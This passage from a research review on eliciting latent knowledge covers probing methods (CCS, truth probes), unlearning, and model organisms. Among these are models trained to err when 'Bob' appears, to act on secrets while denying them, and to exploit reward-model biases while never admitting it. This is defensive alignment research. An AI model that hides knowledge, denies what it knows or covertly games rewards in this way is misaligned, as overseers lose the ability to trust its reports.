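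An edit can change a model's answer without changing the stored fact. Suppose we want Predictor A to forecast an empty pedestal when both actuators fire. We could change the weights that compute T, or set to zero the weight that carries T to the output. Both edits work, but only the first changes A's rule for when tampering happens. After the second, A still computes T = 1, and a probe could still read it. So a successful edit shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but not that they contained the fact. Tracing is also limited, because it restores activations on one input and so finds a step in processing that input.

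### Facts that are stored but hard to extract

A model may have memorised a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, in that order. The networks learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the networks on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

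| Biographies in the original training | Accuracy on people whose questions were new |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different words | 41% |
| One wording per person, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different words and random orders | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% came largely from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. Larger networks and more training did not solve the problem. But adding questions about half of the people to the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with only one biography per person.

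Probes suggested why. In the networks that had seen one biography per person, a nearly linear probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to about 100%. In the networks trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the probe was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared. The first kind of network had apparently learned something like "the person with this birth date, university and major works at Meta", and the second had learned "Anya works at Meta".

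By the weight test, the first network knows where Anya works, because a different employer in her biography would have led to different weights. By the results of a probe, it would not know just after her name but would know after her university and major. Letting the network recite the whole biography would usually reveal the employer. The models that Gekhman and colleagues studied failed differently, because they ranked the right answer highly but did not state it. Here, the activations after the name alone seem to contain nothing that a simple probe could use to rank the right answer.

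A large model may store a great many such facts. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates from controlled datasets that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, storing one employer out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, or about five parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A developer who examines activations one input at a time will see very little of this knowledge without knowing which inputs to try.

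### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is a practical case where defining knowledge by activations or by weights leads to different conclusions. RMU, an unlearning method, trains a model so that harmful prompts produce disrupted activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes on such models don't reach high accuracy, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the information. Under a definition based on decoding the activations, the model would wrongly count as having lost the knowledge.

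Deeb and Roger's own test uses independent facts, so learning some of them doesn't help the model guess the rest. They applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts each, retrained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. If the model answers the fifth group correctly, the retraining can't have taught it those answers, so the weights must still have contained them. They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. In cases where unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities, retraining recovered at least 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from its original training.

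This is strong evidence that the methods mostly hid the facts, but it doesn't mean that 88% of the information survived. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a model that originally scored 70% would "recover" 36% of its accuracy by guessing. A low score after retraining would be weaker evidence than a high one, because a better attack might still find the facts.

Other methods do not change the weights, so by Deeb and Roger's definition they remove nothing. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, describes methods that corrupt the input, filter the model's written reasoning or edit its activations while it runs. It warns that these may suppress the output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

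Retraining on some facts to recover others resembles the original plan for ELK, in which developers train a reporter on questions people can answer and hope it answers the rest honestly. But Deeb and Roger knew the answers to the test questions, and the same unlearning procedure had hidden both sets of facts, so undoing it for one set could undo it for the other. A developer who wants to know whether the diamond is gone has neither advantage.

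### Regularities that no document states

The fact about the alloy might not appear in any single training document. A model could learn it from thousands of repair records that each mention only one broken part and the temperature that day. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer this kind of hidden structure from scattered training data and put it into words. When this works, the developer can elicit general knowledge by asking for it, without finding the relevant weights or inventing a case in which a part gets hot.

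If the model fails to state the rule, however, the developer learns much less. The model may never have learned the rule, or it may use the rule to forecast which parts will break without being able to describe it. If the developer already suspects the alloy, they could distinguish these possibilities by giving the model matched cases that differ only in temperature. If the model forecast more breakages at high temperatures, this would show that something in its weights has the same effect as the rule. As with predictor B, it would not show that the model represents the reason.

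## Whether the target is truth, belief, credence or knowledge

If the repair records are wrong, a model that learns about the alloy from them will learn something false. A developer who asks that model about the alloy might want any of four things. The truth is how the alloy behaves, whatever the model has learned. A belief is what the model takes to be true, and it may be false. A credence is a degree of confidence, given as a probability. Knowledge has to be true, and most philosophers add that it can't be true just by luck.

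Truth, belief, credence and knowledge usually agree in clear cases, so people can use the words loosely there. They differ when the predictor is wrong, lucky or unsure.

### Wrong, lucky and unsure predictors

Suppose the wire that carries a1 to predictor A sticks at 1. One evening only the second actuator fires, so the diamond stays in place, but A receives two 1s and wrongly computes D = 0. On another evening the same thing happens, but a burglar takes the diamond through the roof. A computes D = 0 again, and this time the answer is correct, but only by luck.

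Suppose a more elaborate version of A allows for faulty wires and puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 70%. The table gives the ideal answer to "Is the diamond gone?" for each target.

| Case | Truth | Belief | Credence | Does the predictor know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actuators fire, wires work | Yes | Yes | Near 100% | Yes |
| Stuck wire, diamond safe | No | Yes | Near 100% | No |
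| Stuck wire, burglar takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Near 100% | No |
| 70% confident, diamond gone | Yes | Unclear | 70% | Probably not |

In the first three rows, A has the same inputs and activations. A reporter that reads only A must therefore give the same answer in all three, and can at best report A's belief. Whether that belief is true and amounts to knowledge depends on the wire and the roof. A second camera would help settle this, but a reporter that relied on one would be investigating the vault rather than eliciting what A believes.

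The last row is unclear because nobody has fixed how confident a predictor must be to believe something. Setting a threshold creates another problem. Suppose we say that a predictor believes whatever it finds more than 60% likely, and it is 70% confident that the diamond in each of two unconnected vaults is safe. It then believes that each diamond is safe, but its credence that both are safe is only 49%, so it does not believe that both are. A developer who asks for its beliefs would therefore get quite different information about the vaults from one who asks for its credences.

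Accounts of what a model knows differ in their target. Halpern and Moses define knowledge, and their definition is so strict that A doesn't know about the theft even in the first row if a stuck wire is possible at all. The honest answer, as Friedl and colleagues define it, is a belief, since it can be false. Researchers who use probes usually train them on true labels and then interpret the result as the model's belief. Christiano's test of whether the normal explanation still applies doesn't rely on truth, belief, credence or knowledge.

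Christiano and colleagues combine belief with truth in their standard for a solution. They describe failure as a model giving one answer when a different answer is right in the real world. If the wire sticks, the diamond is safe and the reporter answers "it's still there", the reporter has contradicted A's state and told the truth by accident. This is not a failure by their criteria, but it would be for someone who wanted A's beliefs.

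### Three grades of elicitation

The logician who described Gödelizers, the reporters that invent a new dictionary for each question, argues that developers should aim for beliefs first. The easiest of three grades is an interpreter that tries to report what the predictor believes. It is wrong when the predictor is wrong, and it answers only questions that people already know how to ask.

The next grade adds completeness. Suppose a vault in 1763 holds a lump of jade. Nobody yet knows that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and that jadeite is the one people would care about if they understood the difference. The predictor predicts a chemical process that turns the jadeite into nephrite. Asked whether the jade is still there, a simple interpreter answers "yes". A complete interpreter would explain the distinction or, failing that, warn people that the answer leaves out something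 they have no words for. To detect such cases, it could check the answer under many possible refinements of people's vocabulary and add the warning if the answer is true under some and false under others.

Knowledge is the hardest target because it also requires a guarantee that the predictor's beliefs are true. Someone would have to check those beliefs, which in general means automating science, and then verify that the checking was reliable.

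An interpreter avoids all this work, and beliefs may be enough for one important purpose, which is finding out whether an AI is trying to do what people want. For that, developers need to know what the AI expects its plan to do, even if it is mistaken. An AI that proposes a plan it expects to end in the diamond's theft is dangerous, whereas one that wrongly thinks the diamond is safe has made an error.

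This is a good argument that beliefs are easier to guarantee, but it doesn't show that they are easier to train for. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. A developer can open an ordinary vault to check whether the diamond is there, but has no comparable way to check the predictor's beliefs. The difference between truth and belief matters less for a predictor that is rarely wrong, since its belief is the best available evidence of the truth.

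### Credences

One rule is that a reporter must not give an answer the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. This works well for "yes" and "no" but badly for probabilities. Suppose the predictor's state supports a 90% chance of theft, the reporter gives 10%, and the diamond turns out to be gone. The reporter's answer is misleading, but the theft doesn't make it false, because a forecaster who says 10% every evening should expect a theft on one evening in ten.

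Christiano and colleagues require two estimates to differ by much more than the uncertainty about the quantity before one counts as unambiguously worse. If the quantity is whether the diamond is there, an unsure predictor's uncertainty covers both possibilities, so reporting a 10% chance of theft is rarely unambiguously worse than reporting 90%. Scoring the reports doesn't settle which is worse. If the diamond is gone, the 10% report gets a penalty of log₂(1/0.1), about 3.3 bits, and the 90% report gets about 0.15 bits. If the diamond is safe, the penalties are reversed. The 10% report is worse on average only if theft is likely in such cases, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

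A reporter's probabilities are easier to check over many cases. If on each of twenty evenings it says there is a 10% chance that the diamond is gone, and the diamond is gone on eighteen of them, the reporter is plainly wrong. But this check requires finding out what happened each evening, and it would show that the reporter was inaccurate, not that the predictor was better informed.

The target could instead be the predictor's own credence. The Game of Life predictor has credences, so if it assigns 70% to a claim, reporting 10% would clearly be a misreport. A network that doesn't compute with probabilities may have no credence until someone chooses a decoder.

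Economists elicit people's credences by paying them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the Brier score, under which a person who announces a credence x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 70%, 75 cents by announcing 50% and 70 cents by announcing 100%, so they do best by announcing their actual credence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Training a reporter with a similar score rewards the reporter's own best estimate of the labels, which need not match the predictor's credence.

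### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a model's beliefs without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They give the model each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and record the activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.

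A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to lower this loss, averaged over the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second punishes a probe that avoids committing itself.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
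|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the second row gives 85% for "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ everywhere leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

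"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as the accuracy of asking directly.

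The result closest to elicitation came from the model UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have been repeating errors it knew to be errors, but the unfamiliar format could also explain the drop, since they note in a footnote that the model behaved similarly when the earlier answers were correct. They did not test models that lie on purpose. They also say that the method needs a model that actually judges a statement while reading it, not just one that can.

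### Consistency does not single out truth

Suppose a probe answers "yes" to every odd-numbered question and "no" to every even-numbered one. For odd questions, p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, and for even questions the reverse. Every pair is consistent and confident, so the loss is zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss can be zero in this way for any sorting of questions into two groups. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that we can change any probe's answers to whatever we like without changing its loss, by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on the questions whose answers we want to reverse.

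These results show that bad probes can score perfectly, but they don't show that training finds such probes or that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. With these words added, CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The simpler methods had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and so had many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

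In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative. The methods' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer. In a subtler version, earlier examples showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly got the company texts right.

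A probe trained on correct labels did well in all of these experiments, so the information was present, but nothing in CCS favored it over other prominent information. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the subtraction step. This step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily the model's knowledge.

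The clustering results also suggest that consistency contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues had reached 70.1% accuracy just by finding the direction in which the paired activations differed most. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

Better consistency tests, with conjunctions and other logical combinations, would exclude the banana feature, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that simulated beliefs would still pass. Representing what various people think helps a model predict what they write, and each person's opinions are roughly consistent. Burns has suggested that a model would have few features this consistent, so developers could list them and pick out the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model trained on the Internet could usefully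 represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

Consistency also doesn't rule out ELK's central worry, a human simulator, whose answers are as consistent as a direct translator's. When both actuators fire, the simulator is sure that the diamond is in place and sure that it isn't missing, which gives zero loss. Consistency is a reasonable requirement for credences, but a consistent set of credences can be wrong about everything.

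### Probes and the word "not"

Labels avoid the banana problem, but a probe trained on them can learn something that goes along with truth only in its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used LLaMA 30b to rebuild probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about animals, cities, inventions and other topics. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

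| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, not negated | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after more training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

Even after extra training that included the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, the probes were only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy in the second row is below 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% right, since it would be wrong whenever it had been right about the original sentence. The probes in that row apparently responded to "not" a little, but mostly to something the two sentences shared, perhaps how familiar the association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun" is.

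Later probes have handled negation better. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complicated lies with 95% accuracy. So the problem with negation was at least partly in the probes. The general problem remains, though, because a probe can pass every test of negation and still detect whether a statement is widely accepted instead of whether it is true.

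Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) also question whether true and false are the right categories. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, they argue that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. A probe with only two classes has to label "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way" true or false, although the model presumably has no belief either way. Their probe also uses conformal prediction, which controls how often a classifier is wrong on data similar to its calibration data.

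Even a perfect truth probe could miss deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead people without saying anything false. When both actuators fire, for example, "The camera shows a diamond" is true but misleading, so a developer who checks the model's sentences for falsehood would find nothing. Using the probe to test whether the model's activations represent the diamond as gone gives the developer a better chance of catching the deception, but only if they think to check for that.

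### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation inside a language model counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for requiring it, even though beliefs can be false. First, we posit beliefs partly to explain why a model performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Second, we need questions to start from. A linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language begins with simple matters, such as whether it's raining, and assumes that the speakers are mostly right about them. Once the method works on such questions, developers can use it to find the model's false beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met the accuracy standard but then failed on negations,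 so accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough.

Coherence means that the credences roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars is even, but our probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. CCS tests part of this, but that part excludes little, since the probe that detects "Banana" passes it.

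Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and everything else. Without it, developers couldn't use a probe on questions they can't answer themselves. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against it, since the direction separating true from false differed even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical standard, because a better theory of where to look could make a scattered representation readable.

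Use means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model is advising someone on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper. This is hard to test in general because a model can use true beliefs to inform people or to deceive them, depending on its aims. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined in Gemma does badly by this standard, since most of the features that best matched it had little effect on the model's answers.

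Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. If a model becomes less confident that a diamond was stolen because it learns during a conversation that the camera shows the diamond, it is updating on evidence. If its credence changes because we rephrased the question, we may doubt that it has a credence about the theft at all. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable during training, because the weights are changing too.

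A representation of what people would conclude could do well on the first three standards. It would be accurate wherever developers can test it, because they can only test accuracy on settled questions, where people's conclusions are true. It would be about as coherent as people are, and it could cover every subject. The case against the human simulator therefore depends mainly on the standard of use. In predictor A, changing D when exactly one actuator fires changes the forecast, which is good evidence that the forecast depends on the diamond rather than on anyone's opinion of it. But in a language model that learned to write what people find convincing, changing a representation of human opinion might also change the output.

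## Whether planted knowledge can stand in for a definition

Nobody can check an account of belief against an ordinary language model, because nobody has an independent record of what the model believes. Some researchers therefore train a model to know something and to hide or contradict it, then test whether a method can recover that knowledge. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Like Christiano and colleagues' clear cases, model organisms let researchers start work without a definition, but the correct answers come from how the model was trained instead of from people's agreement.

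Researchers still have to decide whether the training worked, which means deciding whether the model knows the planted fact. They have used several rules for this, and the rules correspond to positions that conflict even on cases as simple as predictors A and B.

### Models that err when "Bob" appears

Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the prompt contains the word "Bob". They then tried to recover the right answer from the models' activations even when the output was wrong.

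The measure of success was the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. The best probe, a logistic regression trained on contrast pairs (the same question with opposite answers), recovered 89% of the gap in this measure between prompts where the model is truthful and prompts where it is not. In an invented example where the model's own outputs score 0.95 without "Bob" and 0.15 with it, the probe would score about 0.86 on prompts with "Bob". On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75% of the gap, which would be a score of 0.75 in the same example.

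The probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually tracked the right answer regardless of what the model said. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers, scoring 0.95 on the same kind of scale.

The study counts a model as knowing the answer to a question about Bob if it can answer that sort of question correctly when Bob isn't mentioned. Recovering the answer then means decoding it, so the study fits with accounts that define knowledge as decodable information. Under this rule, a model can know the right answer even if that answer has no effect on its output.

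The rule assumes that the model's ability carries over to prompts with "Bob", which may be false. Suppose the planted error makes every sum one too large, so the model outputs 63 for 27 + 35. One model could compute 62 and then add 1. Another could add the extra 1 in the units column, get 13, carry as usual, and reach 63 without computing 62. Their outputs are identical, but only the first model has the right answer in its activations.

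The probes are good evidence that the quirky models mostly had the right answer internally, since a linear probe is unlikely to do arithmetic itself. The 11% of the gap that the best probe didn't recover is harder to interpret. The model may have had the answer in a form the probe couldn't read, or it may not have computed it. The researchers know the right answer to every question, but they don't know, independently of the probes, whether the model had it on a given prompt.

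### Models that act on a secret and deny it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information in their answers and to deny having it when asked.

| Family | What the model knows | How it uses the information | Training examples about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, such as "gold" | Gives hints so that the user can guess the word | 300 conversations |
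| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction while answering the user | About 43,000 |
| User Gender | That the user is female (or, in another version, male) | Gives advice suited to that gender | 500 |

The secret word never appears in the Taboo model's prompt or training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The gender models also have to infer the user's gender from the answers they learn to give.

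Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them new tasks that they could do well only by using the secret. For example, they asked the Taboo models to give hints for a word of their choice, and expected a model that had learned its secret word to keep choosing it. The trained models scored far above the original models, and about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

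This treats knowledge as information the model uses, so a model counts as knowing something if it uses it on a new task. Such use is better evidence than success on a different prompt, because the researchers observe it directly. But the information doesn't have to be true. The female version of the gender model gives advice suited to a woman even if a man is asking, so the researchers planted something closer to a belief, or a fixed assumption, than to knowledge. That doesn't matter much for testing elicitation if the aim is to find out what the model takes for granted.

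A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret from a conversation and the output of an elicitation technique. The best techniques worked only by controlling the text that the model had to continue. With them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but did poorly on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. Techniques that read the model's activations also helped, though less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except slightly on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

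They attribute the weaker results from activations to the model's ability to refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations during that refusal. It is still in the weights, and the model will use it in the next conversation that calls for it. During the refusal, then, the model may not know the secret under a definition based on what a probe can decode from the current input, but it does know it under a definition based on whether the model uses the fact elsewhere.

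### Training a second personality to report on the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on a model that Anthropic designed as an auditing exercise. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on false claims about the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One claim is that the reward model favours answers that give countries' populations in brackets. The Llama model writes its answers to exploit these supposed biases, and Anthropic also trained it never to admit doing so. Because the biases are fictional, another model could not have learned about them elsewhere.

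Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer honestly and give a pass or fail verdict. In the version shown below, they trained the adapter on about 3,150 answers from an ordinary Llama model, covering faults such as sycophancy and oversimplification. None of this data mentioned the fictional biases. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

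| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| With the adapter on throughout the review | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| With the adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues often compare 96% with 0%, but the 96% is an average over both kinds of answer, and the same average for the model without the adapter is 50%. The ordinary Llama model is the more informative comparison. It had no knowledge of the planted biases and still identified nearly half of the exploiting answers, so many of them could be detected from the text alone.

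The written reviews are stronger evidence than the scores. They often named the particular bias behind an answer, and sometimes the invented Oxford study from the fiction. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it often listed the biases. They got the same average of 96.0% with an adapter trained on the biased model's own answers, leaving out every topic close to exploiting rewards. The model could hardly have done this unless its weights contained the information.

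On this approach, a model knows something if it can report it after a small amount of training on other topics. This is one of the accounts that define knowledge by how much effort it takes to extract, and the training counts as part of that effort. Deeb and Roger's retraining test works in a similar way.

The results show less clearly what the model represented while writing its answer. With the adapter on throughout the review, the model rereads its answer with altered weights, so its activations differ from those that produced the answer. When the reviewer had to work from the original activations, the average fell to 84.8%, or to 87.3% with the adapter trained on the biased model's own answers. The higher scores therefore show mainly that the weights contain the biases.

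Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much their reviewers relied on the model's own reasoning. They trained one reviewer for a Gemma model on Gemma's answers and another on answers by a different model, Qwen. Pairing the answers with the wrong system prompts at test time lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's answers and 4.5 points for Qwen's. Because Gemma did no reasoning of its own when Qwen wrote the answers, Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of what it had been doing. They call this estimate approximate, and it assumes that surface clues matter equally in both cases. It suggests little more than that surface clues and Gemma's knowledge both contribute.

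Dietz and colleagues also need a definition to make their training data, because the reviewer should learn to confess only to faults that the model was aware of. They acknowledge that "we do not know what the model was actually thinking". They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare answers written under a neutral prompt with answers written under a prompt designed to encourage a fault, and then write the confession used for training. The reviewer could therefore learn to predict what Claude would say about an answer, which is the human simulator problem with Claude as the judge instead of a human.

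The reviewers were very bad at detecting invented statistics unless they had trained on that fault. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent an invented statistic as false when it writes it. In that case the reviewer had nothing to report, but if the model did represent the statistic as false, the method failed. Planting a fictional bias doesn't show which explanation is right.

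### Whether planted facts resemble ordinary ones

A method can do well on a planted fact because the planting made it easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on seemingly unrelated text. An automated investigator could often work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the differences, which were much stronger than any left by ordinary chat training. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data.

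Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an earlier draft, they hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training of the Taboo and gender models, and techniques that read activations were unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. In the final version, they used ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret. This is a good correction, but they still warn that secrets that arise in a long, varied training process may be spread more widely through the network than planted ones.

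In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a claim as true. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks and defended it under challenge, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. These tests are close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief.

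One implanted claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied it when writing code for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most implanted claims also survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. When asked to criticise a text containing the law, it identified the law as false, so its behaviour is difficult to describe as either belief or disbelief.

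An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then set a harder test, implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false claims on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. The probes missed only claims of the most plausible kinds, namely all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that.

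A probe can often distinguish an implanted claim from a true one, but Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may be detecting that difference. Either explanation is a problem for testing elicitation methods, because a probe that succeeds on planted claims may be detecting how they were planted.

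Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found that models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. They instead propose training a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim stated in a marked part of the prompt. The model should then treat any new claim placed there as something it already knows.

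The researchers say that by "believes" they mean that the model behaves as if it believes. To meet this standard, the model has to act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims that were not in its training, an 8-billion-parameter model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. When users pushed back, it held to the claims less firmly than a model trained on a single claim.

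Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the prompt. The rate rose, but they warn that training against their own measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. That caution makes sense only if belief depends on what happens inside the model as well as on this sort of behaviour. They also looked inside the model, using a lens like Gurnee and colleagues' to see whether words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the activations while the model relied on a false claim. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as when it stated true facts, whereas in the original model they were much more prominent. This evidence is useful, but a model could disbelieve something without being disposed to say any of the words on the list.

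### Knowledge that nobody planted

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models without planting knowledge in them. Several Chinese companies train their language models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give true ones, and Casademunt and colleagues take the true answers as evidence that the models know the truth. This rule resembles Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's, which requires only one correct answer in 50 attempts, but it is less vulnerable to guessing because the answers are specific historical facts.

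The test used 90 questions and a list of over 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller of the two main models mentioned 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about other subjects, it mentioned 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

A natural test has no complete answer key. The 1,500 facts came from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, so they show what that model knows. When the Qwen model fails to produce one of them, it may be hiding the fact or may never have learned it. With a planted secret, researchers at least know that the model was trained to have it.

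Some of the successful techniques also had the model write as an unbiased speaker. A model trained on the Internet could do that by knowing what Western newspapers say, whatever it believes itself. There is some evidence against this reading. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models judged the answers' accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. But a model could also judge answers by Western standards, whatever it believes itself.

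The most useful result for anyone who relies on model organisms is that some techniques that worked well on planted secrets worked poorly on the censored Qwen models. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation was among the best techniques on the secret-keeping models, but it made the Qwen models less honest than they were with no technique. Features from sparse autoencoders helped the auditor find planted secrets but revealed little about the censored models. Some of the difference comes from quirks of the Qwen models, such as one model's tendency to stop writing too soon. Even so, a developer who ranked these techniques only by their results on planted secrets would have chosen badly for the Qwen models.

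### Facts that nobody can check

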